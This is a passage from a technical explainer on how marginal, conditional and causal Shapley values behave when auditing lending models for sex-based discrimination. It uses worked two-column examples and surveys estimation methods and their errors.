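1. Shuffle each column separately, so that its values land in random rows.
2. Use the shuffled rows both as the people to explain and as the background data.
3. Run KernelSHAP on every shuffled row.
4. Average the absolute scores of each column.

In the loan example, this raises the global score for age from zero to 1/12, the same as the score for loan size. Bhattacharjee and colleagues present the procedure as a fix for a common practice, and say there are better ways to remove features.

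### What an auditor can conclude

The guarantee requires more unrealistic inputs. An ordinary spliced input combines values from two people, while a shuffled row with 20 columns can combine values from 20. In the 2% version, mismatched pairs make up 26% of the inputs in the ordinary calculation, averaged over the four coalitions, and 50% after shuffling, so more of the score depends on outputs that the training data barely constrain.

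A high score after shuffling is therefore poor evidence against a lender. Suppose that, in the exact version, a model returns 1/2 for every real applicant but would return 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). Sex scores 0.25 with or without shuffling, although the model treats all real applicants the same.

Small scores can mislead too, because rows that resemble real applicants may be extremely rare after shuffling. Suppose a file contains sex and ten yes-or-no columns that are identical to one another and unrelated to sex. The model returns the applicant's sex if the ten columns agree, and 1/2 if they don't. The columns agree for every real applicant, so the model's output for real applicants depends entirely on sex. After shuffling, they agree in one row in 512, and the score for sex is about 0.001, compared with about 0.30 in the ordinary calculation.

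The theorem still holds here, since sex hardly affects the outputs on shuffled rows. But the auditor cares about real applicants, and only the exact theorem gives a guarantee for them. The auditor could catch this model with a simpler check, by changing only the sex field in each real applicant's record and seeing whether the output changes. The same check on age exposes the model in the loan example.

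Even an exact zero across the extended support shows only that the program does not use the column. The model *f* = *Z* passes this test for sex, although in the exact version its output divides people entirely by sex. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish fairness criteria by the kind of irrelevance they require. Demographic parity requires the output to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. A model can ignore the field that records the attribute and still violate this requirement, and *f* = *Z* violates it as badly as a model can.

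The same certificate is more useful for a suspected proxy. If the job code scores exactly zero across the extended support, it has no effect on the output, so no information about sex can reach the decision through that field. The auditor can rightly clear the column, but not the whole model, since another column may carry the same information.

Raskutti and colleagues' criterion treats a column as a proxy if it carries information about the protected attribute beyond what the remaining columns carry. As with LOCO, ten copies of sex would all go undetected, because each is redundant given the other nine.

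### When the conditional score is zero as well

The conditional version draws missing features from people who share the known values, so it avoids combinations that never occur. If a column's conditional score is zero for every real applicant, cancellation of the kind in the loan example is impossible. To see this, multiply each applicant's score by their output and average over all applicants. For conditional value functions, the result is

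$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\varphi_i(X)\bigr]=\sum_{S\,:\,i\notin S} w_S\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

When all the scores are zero, the left side is zero. Every weight on the right is positive, so each squared difference must also be zero. For the empty coalition, the difference is between the average output for the applicant's group and the average over everyone. Therefore, if all the conditional scores for the protected column are zero, all groups have the same average output.

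Groups with equal averages can still be treated very differently. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A feature *X*₁ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The protected feature is its square, *X*₂ = *X*₁², so one group has *X*₂ = 1 and the other *X*₂ = 4. The model is linear in *X*₁ and does not use *X*₂. In the simplest case, it returns *X*₁ itself.

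The marginal score of *X*₂ is zero because the model does not use it. The conditional score takes one more step. The values of *X*₁ are symmetric around zero in both groups, so knowing only the group leaves the expected output at zero. Once *X*₁ is known, the output is known, and the group adds nothing. The score is therefore

$$\varphi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=0.$$

Yet the outputs are −1 and 1 in one group and −2 and 2 in the other. If a lender approves everyone with an output above 1.5, it approves half of the second group and nobody in the first.

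An auditor could have found this by explaining the approvals instead of the model's raw output. The two groups' approval rates are 1/2 and 0, and the overall rate is 1/4, so the conditional score of *X*₂ becomes 1/8 in one group and −1/8 in the other. The marginal score stays at zero because the approval rule does not use *X*₂ either. A conditional score of zero is therefore about the average of the quantity the auditor chose to explain, and the quantities explained in a lending audit should usually include the decision.

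A conditional score of zero also doesn't show how the model treats new combinations of feature values. In the exact version, the model that returns 1/2 for all existing applicants has conditional scores of zero, but it would decide by sex if mismatched applicants arrived.

According to Mougan and colleagues, if a model is linear and all its features are independent, the protected feature's score is zero for everyone exactly when the model's output is independent of that feature. But when the features are independent, none of them can be a proxy for the protected feature, and proxies are what the auditor is looking for.

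For dependent features, they propose testing the scores of the other columns. By their definition, a model gives equal treatment if its Shapley scores have the same distribution in every group. The auditor trains a classifier to predict a person's group from the scores and checks whether its AUC on new people exceeds 0.5. In their example, the size of the score for *X*₁ reveals the group perfectly, but a linear classifier would miss this because the scores are symmetric around zero.

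This test is stricter than comparing outputs. Since the scores add up to the output minus a constant, equal distributions of scores imply equal distributions of outputs, but outputs can match when scores differ. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a model where this happens because it favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another. A model can also fail the test because groups differ in legitimate features such as income, so failing does not by itself show that the model uses a proxy.

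The table lists what each kind of zero rules out, assuming that the auditor has computed the scores without error.

| Zero score for a column | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, for one applicant | A net effect after averaging over coalitions | Effects that cancel, even for that applicant |
| Marginal, for every real applicant | Use of the column, if every combination occurs in the data | Use of the column, if some combinations are missing |
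| Marginal, across the extended support | Any use of the column on that support | Decisions by the same trait through other columns |
| Marginal, small but not zero on shuffled data | A large average effect on shuffled rows, if the bound is tight enough | A large effect on real applicants |
| Conditional, for every real applicant | A difference in average output between groups defined by the column | Outputs distributed differently in each group, and use of the column for new combinations |

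## Conditional Shapley values

In the conditional version, the value of a coalition is the average output among people who share the applicant's known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

If the coalition contains only age, a nineteen-year-old's missing income and mortgage history are filled in from other nineteen-year-olds. The average uses only real people's records, so two models that give every real person the same output have the same conditional scores.

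### The scores in the two-column example

Take the applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1 in the exact version, and leave the outputs for the mismatched pairs open, as *u* and *w*. Everyone with *A* = 1 also has *Z* = 1, so *v*({*A*}) is *f*(1, 1), which is 1. For the same reason *v*({*Z*}) is 1. The average output is 1/2, so

$$\varphi_A=\varphi_Z=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14.$$

The conditional score contains neither *u* nor *w*, so, unlike the marginal score, it is 1/4 whether the model copies sex, copies the job code or averages the two.

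In the 2% version, suppose the model is *f* = *A*. Among applicants with *Z* = 1, 98% have *A* = 1, so *v*({*Z*}) = 0.98, while *v*({*A*}) = 1. The scores are

$$\varphi_A=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-0.98)=0.26,\qquad \varphi_Z=\tfrac12\bigl(0.98-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.24.$$

If the model is *f* = *Z*, the two numbers change places. For any other outputs on the mismatched pairs,

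$$\varphi_A=0.255+0.005\,u-0.015\,w.$$

The marginal formula had the same constant but multiplied *u* by 0.245 and *w* by 0.255. The mismatched pairs still affect the conditional version, because real people have them, but they get far less weight.

The applicants who do have mismatched columns get very different scores from everyone else.

| Applicant (*A*, *Z*) | Model | Output | Score for sex | Score for job code |
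|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | *f* = *A* | 1 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| (1, 1) | *f* = *Z* | 1 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| (1, 0) | *f* = *A* | 1 | 0.74 | −0.24 |
| (1, 0) | *f* = *Z* | 0 | 0.24 | −0.74 |

For a mismatched applicant, the column that the model uses gets a score about three times as large as the other column's. An auditor who looked at the 200 mismatched applicants out of 10,000 could tell the two models apart. But the global scores for *f* = *A* are 0.27 for sex and 0.24 for the job code, which most auditors would treat as a tie.

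### What the scores detect, and which columns they blame

A lender cannot hide its use of sex from conditional Shapley values by inferring sex from other columns. This is why the score for sex barely changed when Frye and colleagues penalised their census network for responding to the sex field.

Sex can have a conditional Shapley value even if the model has no sex column. As long as the auditor knows each applicant's sex, the average output among women is well defined, so sex can be a player in the game like any other feature. If the lender deletes sex and trains *f* = *Z*, sex still has a score of 0.24. Mase and colleagues relied on the same idea when they found positive scores for race in the COMPAS ratings.

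The calculation that detects the rebuilt attribute also gives the job code a score of 0.24 when the model is *f* = *A*, which does not use the job code. Janzing and colleagues use the version of this example in which the job code matches *A* exactly, with different variable names, to prove that a column can have a non-zero conditional score even when the model does not depend on it. The dummy axiom does not rule this out, because conditioning on the job code in that version raises *v* from 1/2 to 1.

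Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that such scores depend too heavily on the distribution of the features. The example shows how. If a share *m* of applicants have mismatched columns, split evenly, and the model is *f* = *A*, the scores at *A* = *Z* = 1 are

$$\varphi_A=\tfrac14+\tfrac m2,\qquad \varphi_Z=\tfrac14-\tfrac m2.$$

If mismatches rise from 2% to 10% of applicants, the job code's score falls from 0.24 to 0.20 without any change to the model. A lender could get a different result for the same model by operating in a different town. When the columns are independent, *m* is 1/2 and the scores are 1/2 and 0, the same as the marginal scores.

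Whether 0.24 for an unused column is an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor wants to know what the program uses, the job code should get zero. Since *f* = *A*, deleting the job code would change no decision, and an auditor who blames it almost as much as sex would lead the lender to fix the wrong column. An examiner also can't tell from the scores of matched applicants whether the lender used sex openly or through a proxy.

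Equal scores are correct if the question is what the decisions track. In the exact version, anyone who knows an applicant's job code can predict the decision perfectly, and so can anyone who knows the applicant's sex. Applicants refused by *f* = *A* would also have been refused by *f* = *Z*, so it makes no difference to them which field the program uses.

But decisions can track sex without any proxy. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, and that 60% of men and 40% of women have high incomes, with equal numbers of each sex. For a man with a high income, *v*({sex}) is 0.6 and the average output is 0.5, so sex scores

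$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.05.$$

Income gets the other 0.45. The 0.05 correctly reflects that approvals are more common among men. Whether that amounts to discrimination depends on whether income is a legitimate ground for lending, but the 0.05 would be the same either way.

### When the score describes the data

If the model is very accurate, the conditional score describes the data it was trained on and says nothing specific to the model. Let *Y* be 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model has learnt the true probability of default for every combination of features. Then

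$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=P(Y=1\mid X_S=x_S).$$

The average probability of default among people who share the known values is the default rate among those people. The formula therefore no longer depends on the model, and each column's score depends only on how well that column predicts default, alone and in combination with the others. Frye and colleagues call this the optimal-model limit.

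Frye and colleagues checked it on the random forest that predicted LSD use from ten survey answers. The forest was 82.2% accurate, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer. They then trained a separate forest on every subset of the columns, 1,024 forests in total, and used each forest's accuracy as the value of its subset. Putting these values into the Shapley formula gives the average gain in accuracy from adding each column to the training data. These gains agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, which had been computed without retraining.

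The check covers one small dataset and a model that fits it well, and a badly fitted model could have quite different scores. But lenders try to build accurate models, so auditors should expect to see well-fitted ones fairly often. Two lenders with accurate models trained on the same borrowers would get nearly the same conditional scores, even if only one model uses sex. A high score for sex may mean only that men and women repaid at different rates.

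An auditor who has the repayment records can separate the two by computing the scores twice, once for the model's outputs and once for the actual defaults. By the linearity axiom, the differences between the two sets of scores are the scores for the model's error. If sex has a score well above zero for the error, the model departs from the recorded default rates in a way that varies with sex. If its score is zero for everyone, the groups' average predictions match their default rates, though the records may reflect past discrimination, such as worse loan terms for women.

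### Estimating the conditional average

In the two-column example, an auditor can find the conditional averages by counting. In real files, this soon stops working as the number of columns grows, because too few applicants share the same values. Ten yes-or-no columns divide 10,000 applicants among 1,024 combinations, an average of about ten people each, and 20 columns allow more than a million combinations. If the coalition includes an exact income, often no other applicant matches.

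Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr* that most SHAP-style packages avoid the problem by computing only marginal scores. Their own software, for R and Python, offers a range of conditional estimators. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) divides such estimators into two families. Monte Carlo methods generate plausible values for the missing features, run the model on the completed records and average the outputs. Regression methods predict the model's output directly from the known features.

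The simplest Monte Carlo method takes the missing values from similar people instead of exact matches. shapr's kernel method gives each training row a weight that shrinks with its distance from the applicant on the known features, and by default it keeps the closest rows that together carry 95% of the weight. A narrower kernel makes the matches closer but leaves fewer rows to average. If the kernel is so wide that everyone counts as similar, the result is the marginal score. Even with a sensible width, the method combines the applicant's known values with another person's values for the other features, so its inputs are still spliced, though from people who resemble each other.

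Parametric methods assume a shape for the whole distribution, usually the multivariate normal. If age and income have a correlation of 0.5, and an applicant's age is two standard deviations above the mean, the software draws incomes centred one standard deviation above the mean income, with a spread of 0.87 standard deviations. A refinement, the Gaussian copula, keeps each column's own distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between columns. Neither method is well suited to categorical columns such as job codes.

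Generative methods learn the distribution from the data. The version that Frye and colleagues built is a masked variational autoencoder, which consists of three neural networks:

1. An encoder compresses a complete record into a few hidden numbers, eight for the census data.
2. A decoder turns hidden numbers back into a complete record.
3. A masked encoder receives only the known features and learns to produce the same hidden numbers as the full encoder.

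To fill in a record, the software passes the known features through the masked encoder, draws hidden numbers from the result and decodes them. One trained autoencoder works for every coalition and every model built on the same data. But the auditor still runs the audited model on invented records, and some of these records will be off-manifold if the autoencoder has learnt the dependence between features badly.

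Regression avoids this. Frye and colleagues also trained a surrogate, a network that estimates the audited model's output from incomplete records. Each training example is a real person's record with the features outside a random coalition replaced by −1, a value that never occurs in the data. The target is the audited model's output for the complete record, so the audited model runs only on real records. Minimising the squared error moves the surrogate's output towards the conditional average. In the 2% version with *f* = *A*, for instance, when the surrogate receives only *Z* = 1, the target is 1 in 98% of cases and 0 in the rest, so an output of 0.98 minimises the squared error.

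The auditor has to train a new surrogate for each audited model. Taufiq and colleagues consider this harder than training the model itself, because the surrogate has to work for every pattern of missing features. The auditor can instead fit a separate regression for each coalition, which is usually more accurate but requires 16,382 regressions for a file with 14 columns.

Olsen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations and on real data. Parametric methods did best when their assumption about the distribution was nearly right. For other cases, Olsen and colleagues recommend a generative method or a regression similar in form to the model under audit, such as a tree-based regression for a tree-based model.

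### How large the errors are

Researchers seldom know the true conditional scores for a real dataset, so they evaluate estimates of *v*(*S*) indirectly, by averaging the squared difference between the model's actual output and the estimate over people and coalitions. Even a perfect estimator has some error by this measure, because knowing only some of the features does not determine the output. In the 2% version with *f* = *A*, the best possible estimates of *v*({*Z*}) have an error of 0.0196, compared with 0.25 for the marginal estimate.

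The table gives the errors that Frye and colleagues measured for the random forest on the drug data and the neural network on the census data.

| Data | Marginal average | Masked autoencoder | Surrogate | Counting exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | not feasible |

For the drug data, the lowest possible error, found by exact matching, is 0.0436. The marginal average's error exceeds this by 0.0198, the autoencoder's by 0.0100 and the surrogate's by 0.0005. So the autoencoder removed about half of the avoidable error and the surrogate about 97% of it. The surrogate also varied less when Frye and colleagues repeated the training.

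Nobody knows the lowest possible error for the census data, so we can rank the methods by these numbers but can't tell how close any of them came to that minimum. This uncertainty matters for the experiment with the sex penalty, because Frye and colleagues computed its conditional scores with the autoencoder, the less accurate of their two methods.

Jullum and colleagues note another limit of the measure: it tests the estimates of *v*, not the scores. Errors for different coalitions can cancel in the Shapley formula. In simulations by Olsen and colleagues, however, where the true scores were known, methods with a low error on this measure tended to produce accurate scores.

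### Tabular foundation models

A newer approach reduces the computation needed for separate regressions by using TabPFN, the network tested in *TabularMath*. Its developers pretrained it on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a set of training rows, TabPFN predicts the outcomes for new rows in one pass, with no further training. To estimate a conditional average, an auditor gives it the columns in the coalition, with the audited model's outputs as the outcome, and repeats this for each coalition.

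*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) tested this on simulated data and five real datasets. On abalone measurements, TabPFN's error was 3.3% lower than that of the best earlier method, an autoencoder, and the running time fell from about 12 hours to 4 minutes. The times somewhat overstate TabPFN's speed advantage, because it ran on a graphics processor and the autoencoder ran on an ordinary processor.

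The census income data are closer to lending. Olsen and Christensen explained the predictions of CatBoost, a tree-based model like those many lenders use, for 162 people. The marginal average had an error of 0.041, TabPFN 0.029, and the best tree-based regressions 0.026 to 0.027. TabPFN was probably less accurate than these regressions because its predictions are smooth, while a tree model's outputs change in steps. But it took three days, compared with 35 for the regressions. By default TabPFN averages eight passes over slightly altered inputs, but version 2.5 reached the same error with a single pass in about 11 hours, or four minutes per person.

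TabPFN accepts missing values, so Olsen and Christensen tried giving it complete training rows and leaving the unknown features blank in the rows to be predicted. Two versions of this method had errors of 0.072 and 0.088 on the census data, roughly twice the error of the marginal average. Olsen and Christensen suspect that tables with whole columns missing were rare in the pretraining. Because a conditional estimator can be less accurate than the marginal average, an auditor who labels scores "conditional" should also report how the two compare.

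### Errors in small groups

All of these methods estimate from examples how the features depend on one another, and a small group has few examples. If income is added to the 2% version as a third column, the auditor evaluates the coalition of sex and job code by averaging the model's output over 4,900 people for a matched applicant, but over only 100 for a mismatched one. If outputs vary equally within both groups, the second average has a standard error seven times as large. Training a surrogate also does little to make it accurate for such small groups, and the same is true of training the lender's model. Yet the auditor needs the mismatched applicants' scores to tell whether the model uses sex or the job code.

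Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, measured the effect of sparse data in a simulation with eight correlated features, 1,000 training rows and 250 people to explain. Olsen generated the data, so the true conditional scores were available. For every method, the largest errors fell on the people farthest from the centre of the training data, and these were largely the same people across methods. Methods that correctly assumed a normal distribution made smaller errors at the edges than other methods did, but their errors were still larger there than near the centre.

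Olsen acknowledges that scale explains part of this pattern. People with unusual outputs have larger scores, so the same relative error is larger in absolute terms. In the three cases that Olsen plots, most methods still identified the influential features. An auditor can thus rely more safely on a rough ranking than on exact values, although a small error could reverse the order of 0.26 and 0.24 in the lending example.

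Being far from the centre is also different from belonging to a minority. Studies that did compare protected groups looked at explanation software more generally. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how faithfully four explanation methods reproduce a model's predictions on four standard fairness datasets, and found accuracy gaps of 0.3% to 20.6% between protected groups. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, as expected, because its scores add up to the model's output by construction, but a gap appeared when it used only some of the features. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six methods on three datasets and found that disparities were more common with complex, non-linear models and that SHAP was among the methods more likely to show them.

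These results make it plausible that conditional scores are less accurate for minorities, but neither study tested conditional estimators. An auditor can check a particular case by calculating the squared error separately for each group and comparing it with the error of the marginal average in the same group. Raw errors are not comparable between groups because the lowest possible error may differ.

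### Conditional scores in front of analysts

Accurate scores are of little use if they mislead their readers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight Shapley variants on 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from four public datasets and one dataset of real card payments. For each case, a participant saw the model's risk score and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores, then judged whether the case was risky and reported their confidence. The software chose the Shapley variant at random and sometimes showed no explanation.

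Conditional scores raised confidence more than any other variant. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation, compared with 1.11 for marginal scores. The odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times those without an explanation, but the standard error was 0.19, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. None of the eight variants reliably improved accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, where people trust a system more without deciding better.

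Participants found one of the least realistic variants the clearest. It draws each missing feature separately, so the drawn values may be inconsistent even with one another. How clear people find a variant is evidently a poor guide to whether it runs the model on realistic inputs.

The conditional scores in the experiment were rough. To produce explanations within milliseconds, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a neural network to predict all of a case's scores at once. They compared its results with slower calculations, which for the conditional version drew missing values from similar people. The fast and slow versions agreed on the most important feature in only 63% of cases for conditional scores, compared with 80% for marginal ones. Participants may have gained confidence from charts that often ranked the wrong feature first. They were also looking for fraud and other risks, so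 the experiment does not show whether conditional scores help people find a proxy.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues excluded causal Shapley values and variants that need a generative model because they considered them too slow for production systems. They also thought the causal values depended too much on strong assumptions. The time limit applies to software that has to explain a card payment while an analyst waits. Someone who audits a lending model periodically can wait 11 hours, or even three days, for results, and so can choose an estimator based on accuracy.

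## Causal Shapley values

A conditional score can attribute part of a prediction to a job code that the model ignores, because a person's job and sex each help predict the other. Sex may affect which job a person ends up in, but changing jobs does not change anyone's sex. The causal version of the Shapley value takes the direction of this effect into account.

### Setting a feature in the world

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a coalition as

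$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Here the intervention changes people's actual features, whereas Janzing and colleagues used the same notation for typing values into a program. The auditor therefore needs a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first directly affects the second. To find *v*(*S*), the auditor sets the features in *S* to the applicant's values, removes the arrows leading into them, lets the downstream features respond, and averages the model's outputs.

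*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. If the coalition contains only education, the distribution of seniority changes, because education affects seniority. Age keeps its usual distribution, because education does not affect age. Conditional Shapley values would change the distribution of age too, and marginal Shapley values would change neither.

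Heskes and colleagues split what a feature adds to a coalition into two parts. The direct part is the change in the average output when the model receives the applicant's value for that feature and the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the feature's new value. Averaging each part over all orderings gives a direct and an indirect contribution, which add up to the feature's score. Marginal scores have no indirect part, because they keep the distribution of the missing features fixed.

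To show the difference, Heskes and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and treated season as a cause of the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so they differed between the two days, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation because it fits how people reason about causes, but they did not test it on users.

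### If sex causes the job code

In the exact version of the lending example, suppose that sex causes the job code, and leave the outputs for the mismatched pairs open, with *f*(1, 0) = *u* and *f*(0, 1) = *w*. For the applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1, setting everyone's sex to 1 also changes everyone's job code to 1, so *v*({*A*}) = 1. Setting everyone's job code to 1 leaves their sex alone, so half of them have *A* = 0, and *v*({*Z*}) = (*w* + 1)/2. The scores are

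$$\varphi_A=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac{w+1}{2}\Bigr)=\frac{2-w}{4},\qquad \varphi_Z=\frac w4.$$

The direct part of the score for sex is (1 + *u* − *w*)/4, which is the marginal score, and the indirect part is (1 − *u*)/4. The job code has no indirect part, because it does not affect sex.

| Model | Sex, direct | Sex, indirect | Sex, total | Job code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
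| *f* = *A* | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *f* = *Z* | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| average of *A* and *Z* | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first two rows are close to what an auditor would want. When the model copies sex, the job code scores 0, where the conditional version gave it 1/4. Parafita and colleagues prove that any feature with no causal path to the output scores zero. When the model copies the job code, sex still scores 1/4, all of it indirect. As with conditional scores, this holds even if the lender has deleted the sex column.

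If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the score for sex is at least 1/4, whatever the model outputs for mismatched pairs. For an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 0, the score is −(1 + *u*)/4, so its size is also at least 1/4. A model that returns log odds has no such minimum. If *w* = 2, for example, sex scores 0 for the applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1.

The score still depends on *w* because setting the job code produces the pair (0, 1), which no applicant has. The models in the first and last rows give every applicant the same output, yet sex scores 1/2 in one and 1/4 in the other. The causal score can therefore vary over a range half as wide as the marginal score's. Splitting the causal score makes the problem worse, because *u* cancels in the total but not in the two parts. An auditor who uses the direct part to decide whether the lender uses sex is again relying on a number between 0 and 1/2 that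 the training data do not determine.

In the 2% version, the score for sex becomes

$$\varphi_A=0.495+0.005\,u-0.255\,w.$$

The coefficient of *u* is the same as in the conditional formula, and the coefficient of *w* is the same as in the marginal one. If the model copies sex, the scores are 0.5 for sex and 0 for the job code. If it copies the job code, they are 0.24 and 0.26. The two models' causal scores are much easier to tell apart than their conditional scores, which differ by only 0.02.

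### If a hidden cause produces both

Suppose that neither column affects the other and a hidden common cause produces both. Setting one column doesn't change the distribution of the other, so the causal scores equal the marginal ones. Sex again scores (1 + *u* − *w*)/4, and it scores 0 if the model copies the job code.

Heskes and colleagues prove that causal scores equal marginal ones when hidden common causes produce all the dependence between features. If the features all influence one another instead, causal scores equal conditional ones. An auditor who chooses a causal graph may therefore be choosing between marginal and conditional scores without realizing it.

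An auditor cannot tell from the file which graph is right, because both fit the same table of frequencies. A lender whose model copies the job code would benefit from arguing for a common cause. That argument is weak for sex, since little that happens before conception affects both a person's sex and their later job. It is stronger for race and zip code, because parents pass on both.

The two explanations can also be true together. Parents may pass on race and neighbourhood, while estate agents steer buyers by race. Then even the correct graph does not determine race's attribution. In the exact version, with race in place of sex and zip code in place of the job code, half the people already have a 1 in both columns, and setting race to 1 changes nothing for them. The data don't show how many of the others would have changed zip code. So *v*({*A*}) lies somewhere between 1/2 and 1, and if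 the model's output equals the zip code column, race's Shapley value can be anywhere from 0 to 1/4.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional average but count only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. If sex comes before the job code, sex scores 1/2 and the job code 0 in the exact version, for every *u* and *w*. This avoids impossible applicants, but a model that copies sex gets the same scores as one that copies the job code. In a census income model with 85% accuracy, sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, at about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Heskes and colleagues object that these scores can jump when someone adds an arrow with no effect to the causal graph. If a model returns 1 when two independent yes-or-no columns differ, each column scores 1/4 for an output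 of 1. With an arrow of zero strength from the first to the second, the scores become 0 and 1/2.

### Where the graph would come from

Heskes and colleagues call a fully specified causal model "hardly realistic" and offer a substitute that requires far less knowledge. The auditor sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. In a credit file, age and sex might come first, then education and job, then income and debts. For each group, the auditor also has to say whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. That decision determines whether the method treats the group in the marginal or the conditional way.

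Cickovic and Serafino are more pessimistic. They write that most practical machine-learning projects lack a well-specified causal graph, and that causal SHAP takes a lot of computation and is fragile when there are many features. They have routine use in mind, whereas an auditor who examines one lender a year can spend longer on the graph. But even 20 columns form 190 pairs, and an auditor with a full graph has to defend a claim about each one.

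*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows when some of the arrows in a causal graph can be inferred from a model's behaviour. The method changes one input, keeps the others fixed and averages the change in the prediction. This average differs from zero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that the model reproduces the true probabilities, the dependences in the data match the causal graph, the data include every relevant variable, and no input is an effect of the outcome.

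The condition that the file records every relevant variable fails easily in credit. Suppose money trouble causes both default and missed payments, but the file records only the missed payments. Suppose too that men miss more payments out of carelessness, while men and women default equally often. A man with three missed payments is then less likely to be in money trouble than a woman with three, and an accurate model will use sex to correct for this, although sex has no effect on default. Cheng and colleagues suggest checking whether a column is independent of the outcome, which would catch this case but not every false link.

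### Observing one feature and setting the rest

The missed payments are a collider, a variable with two causes, and holding a collider fixed creates a correlation between its causes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) introduces a causal Shapley value designed to remove this effect. In its example, a doctor measures the blood glucose of a patient who ate breakfast against instructions. Without diabetes, the average reading is 85 plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, and diabetes adds 40. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes after a small breakfast, but it is also the average for a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

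Martin and Haufe observe the feature that they are scoring and set all the others by intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr],$$

where *Y* is the real outcome. Setting a patient's glucose reveals nothing about diabetes, and neither does one breakfast, so the carbohydrates score zero. The price is efficiency: the scores no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Martin and Haufe also have to assume a known graph without hidden common causes, and to fit two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. With 20 columns there are more than ten million such combinations.

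They criticize the causal values of Heskes and colleagues for also giving the breakfast a negative score. That criticism is fair if the goal is to study diabetes, but the negative score is right for an audit of the program, because the program does lower its prediction after a large breakfast. In the credit example, sex would get a cc-Shapley value of zero because it is unrelated to default, even though the lender's model used it openly. The cc-Shapley method is better suited to finding out what default depends on than what a lender's model does.

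### Estimating the causal average

An auditor who has a graph still has to compute an average for every coalition. Earlier work on do-Shapley values, which are causal Shapley values for either a model or a real outcome, derived a separate formula for each coalition and trained models to fill it in. Parafita and colleagues replace all this with one simulation:

1. For every feature, train a model that generates it from its direct causes and random noise.
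2. For a given coalition, overwrite its features with the applicant's values.
3. Generate the remaining features in causal order.
4. Run the audited model on the simulated people and average its outputs.

Parafita and colleagues tested the method 30 times on artificial data with known scores. Flexible simulators came close to the true scores, and a linear one did much worse. A test with a hidden common cause led to similar conclusions. But every simulator used the correct graph, and they warn that the method is sensitive to a wrong one. They also assume that every combination of features has a positive probability. The exact version of the lending example breaks this assumption, and the 2% version only just satisfies it.

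Hidden common causes are allowed if the graph and the data together still determine the effect of each intervention. They do not when race affects zip code directly and the two also share a hidden common cause. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that checking the interventions on single features is enough to establish this condition for every coalition. With 20 columns, that means 20 checks instead of more than a million.

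The methods in both papers also save time by finding coalitions with the same value. If sex affects the output only through the job code, then once the auditor has set the job code, also setting sex doesn't change the coalition's value. This helps little in an audit, since every input feeds directly into the model and no other column can block its effect. Speed is a smaller obstacle than the graph. In a test with 100 variables, Parafita and colleagues trained the simulator in 16 seconds and explained one case in about 21 minutes, using 1,000 random orderings.

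### What it means to set someone's sex

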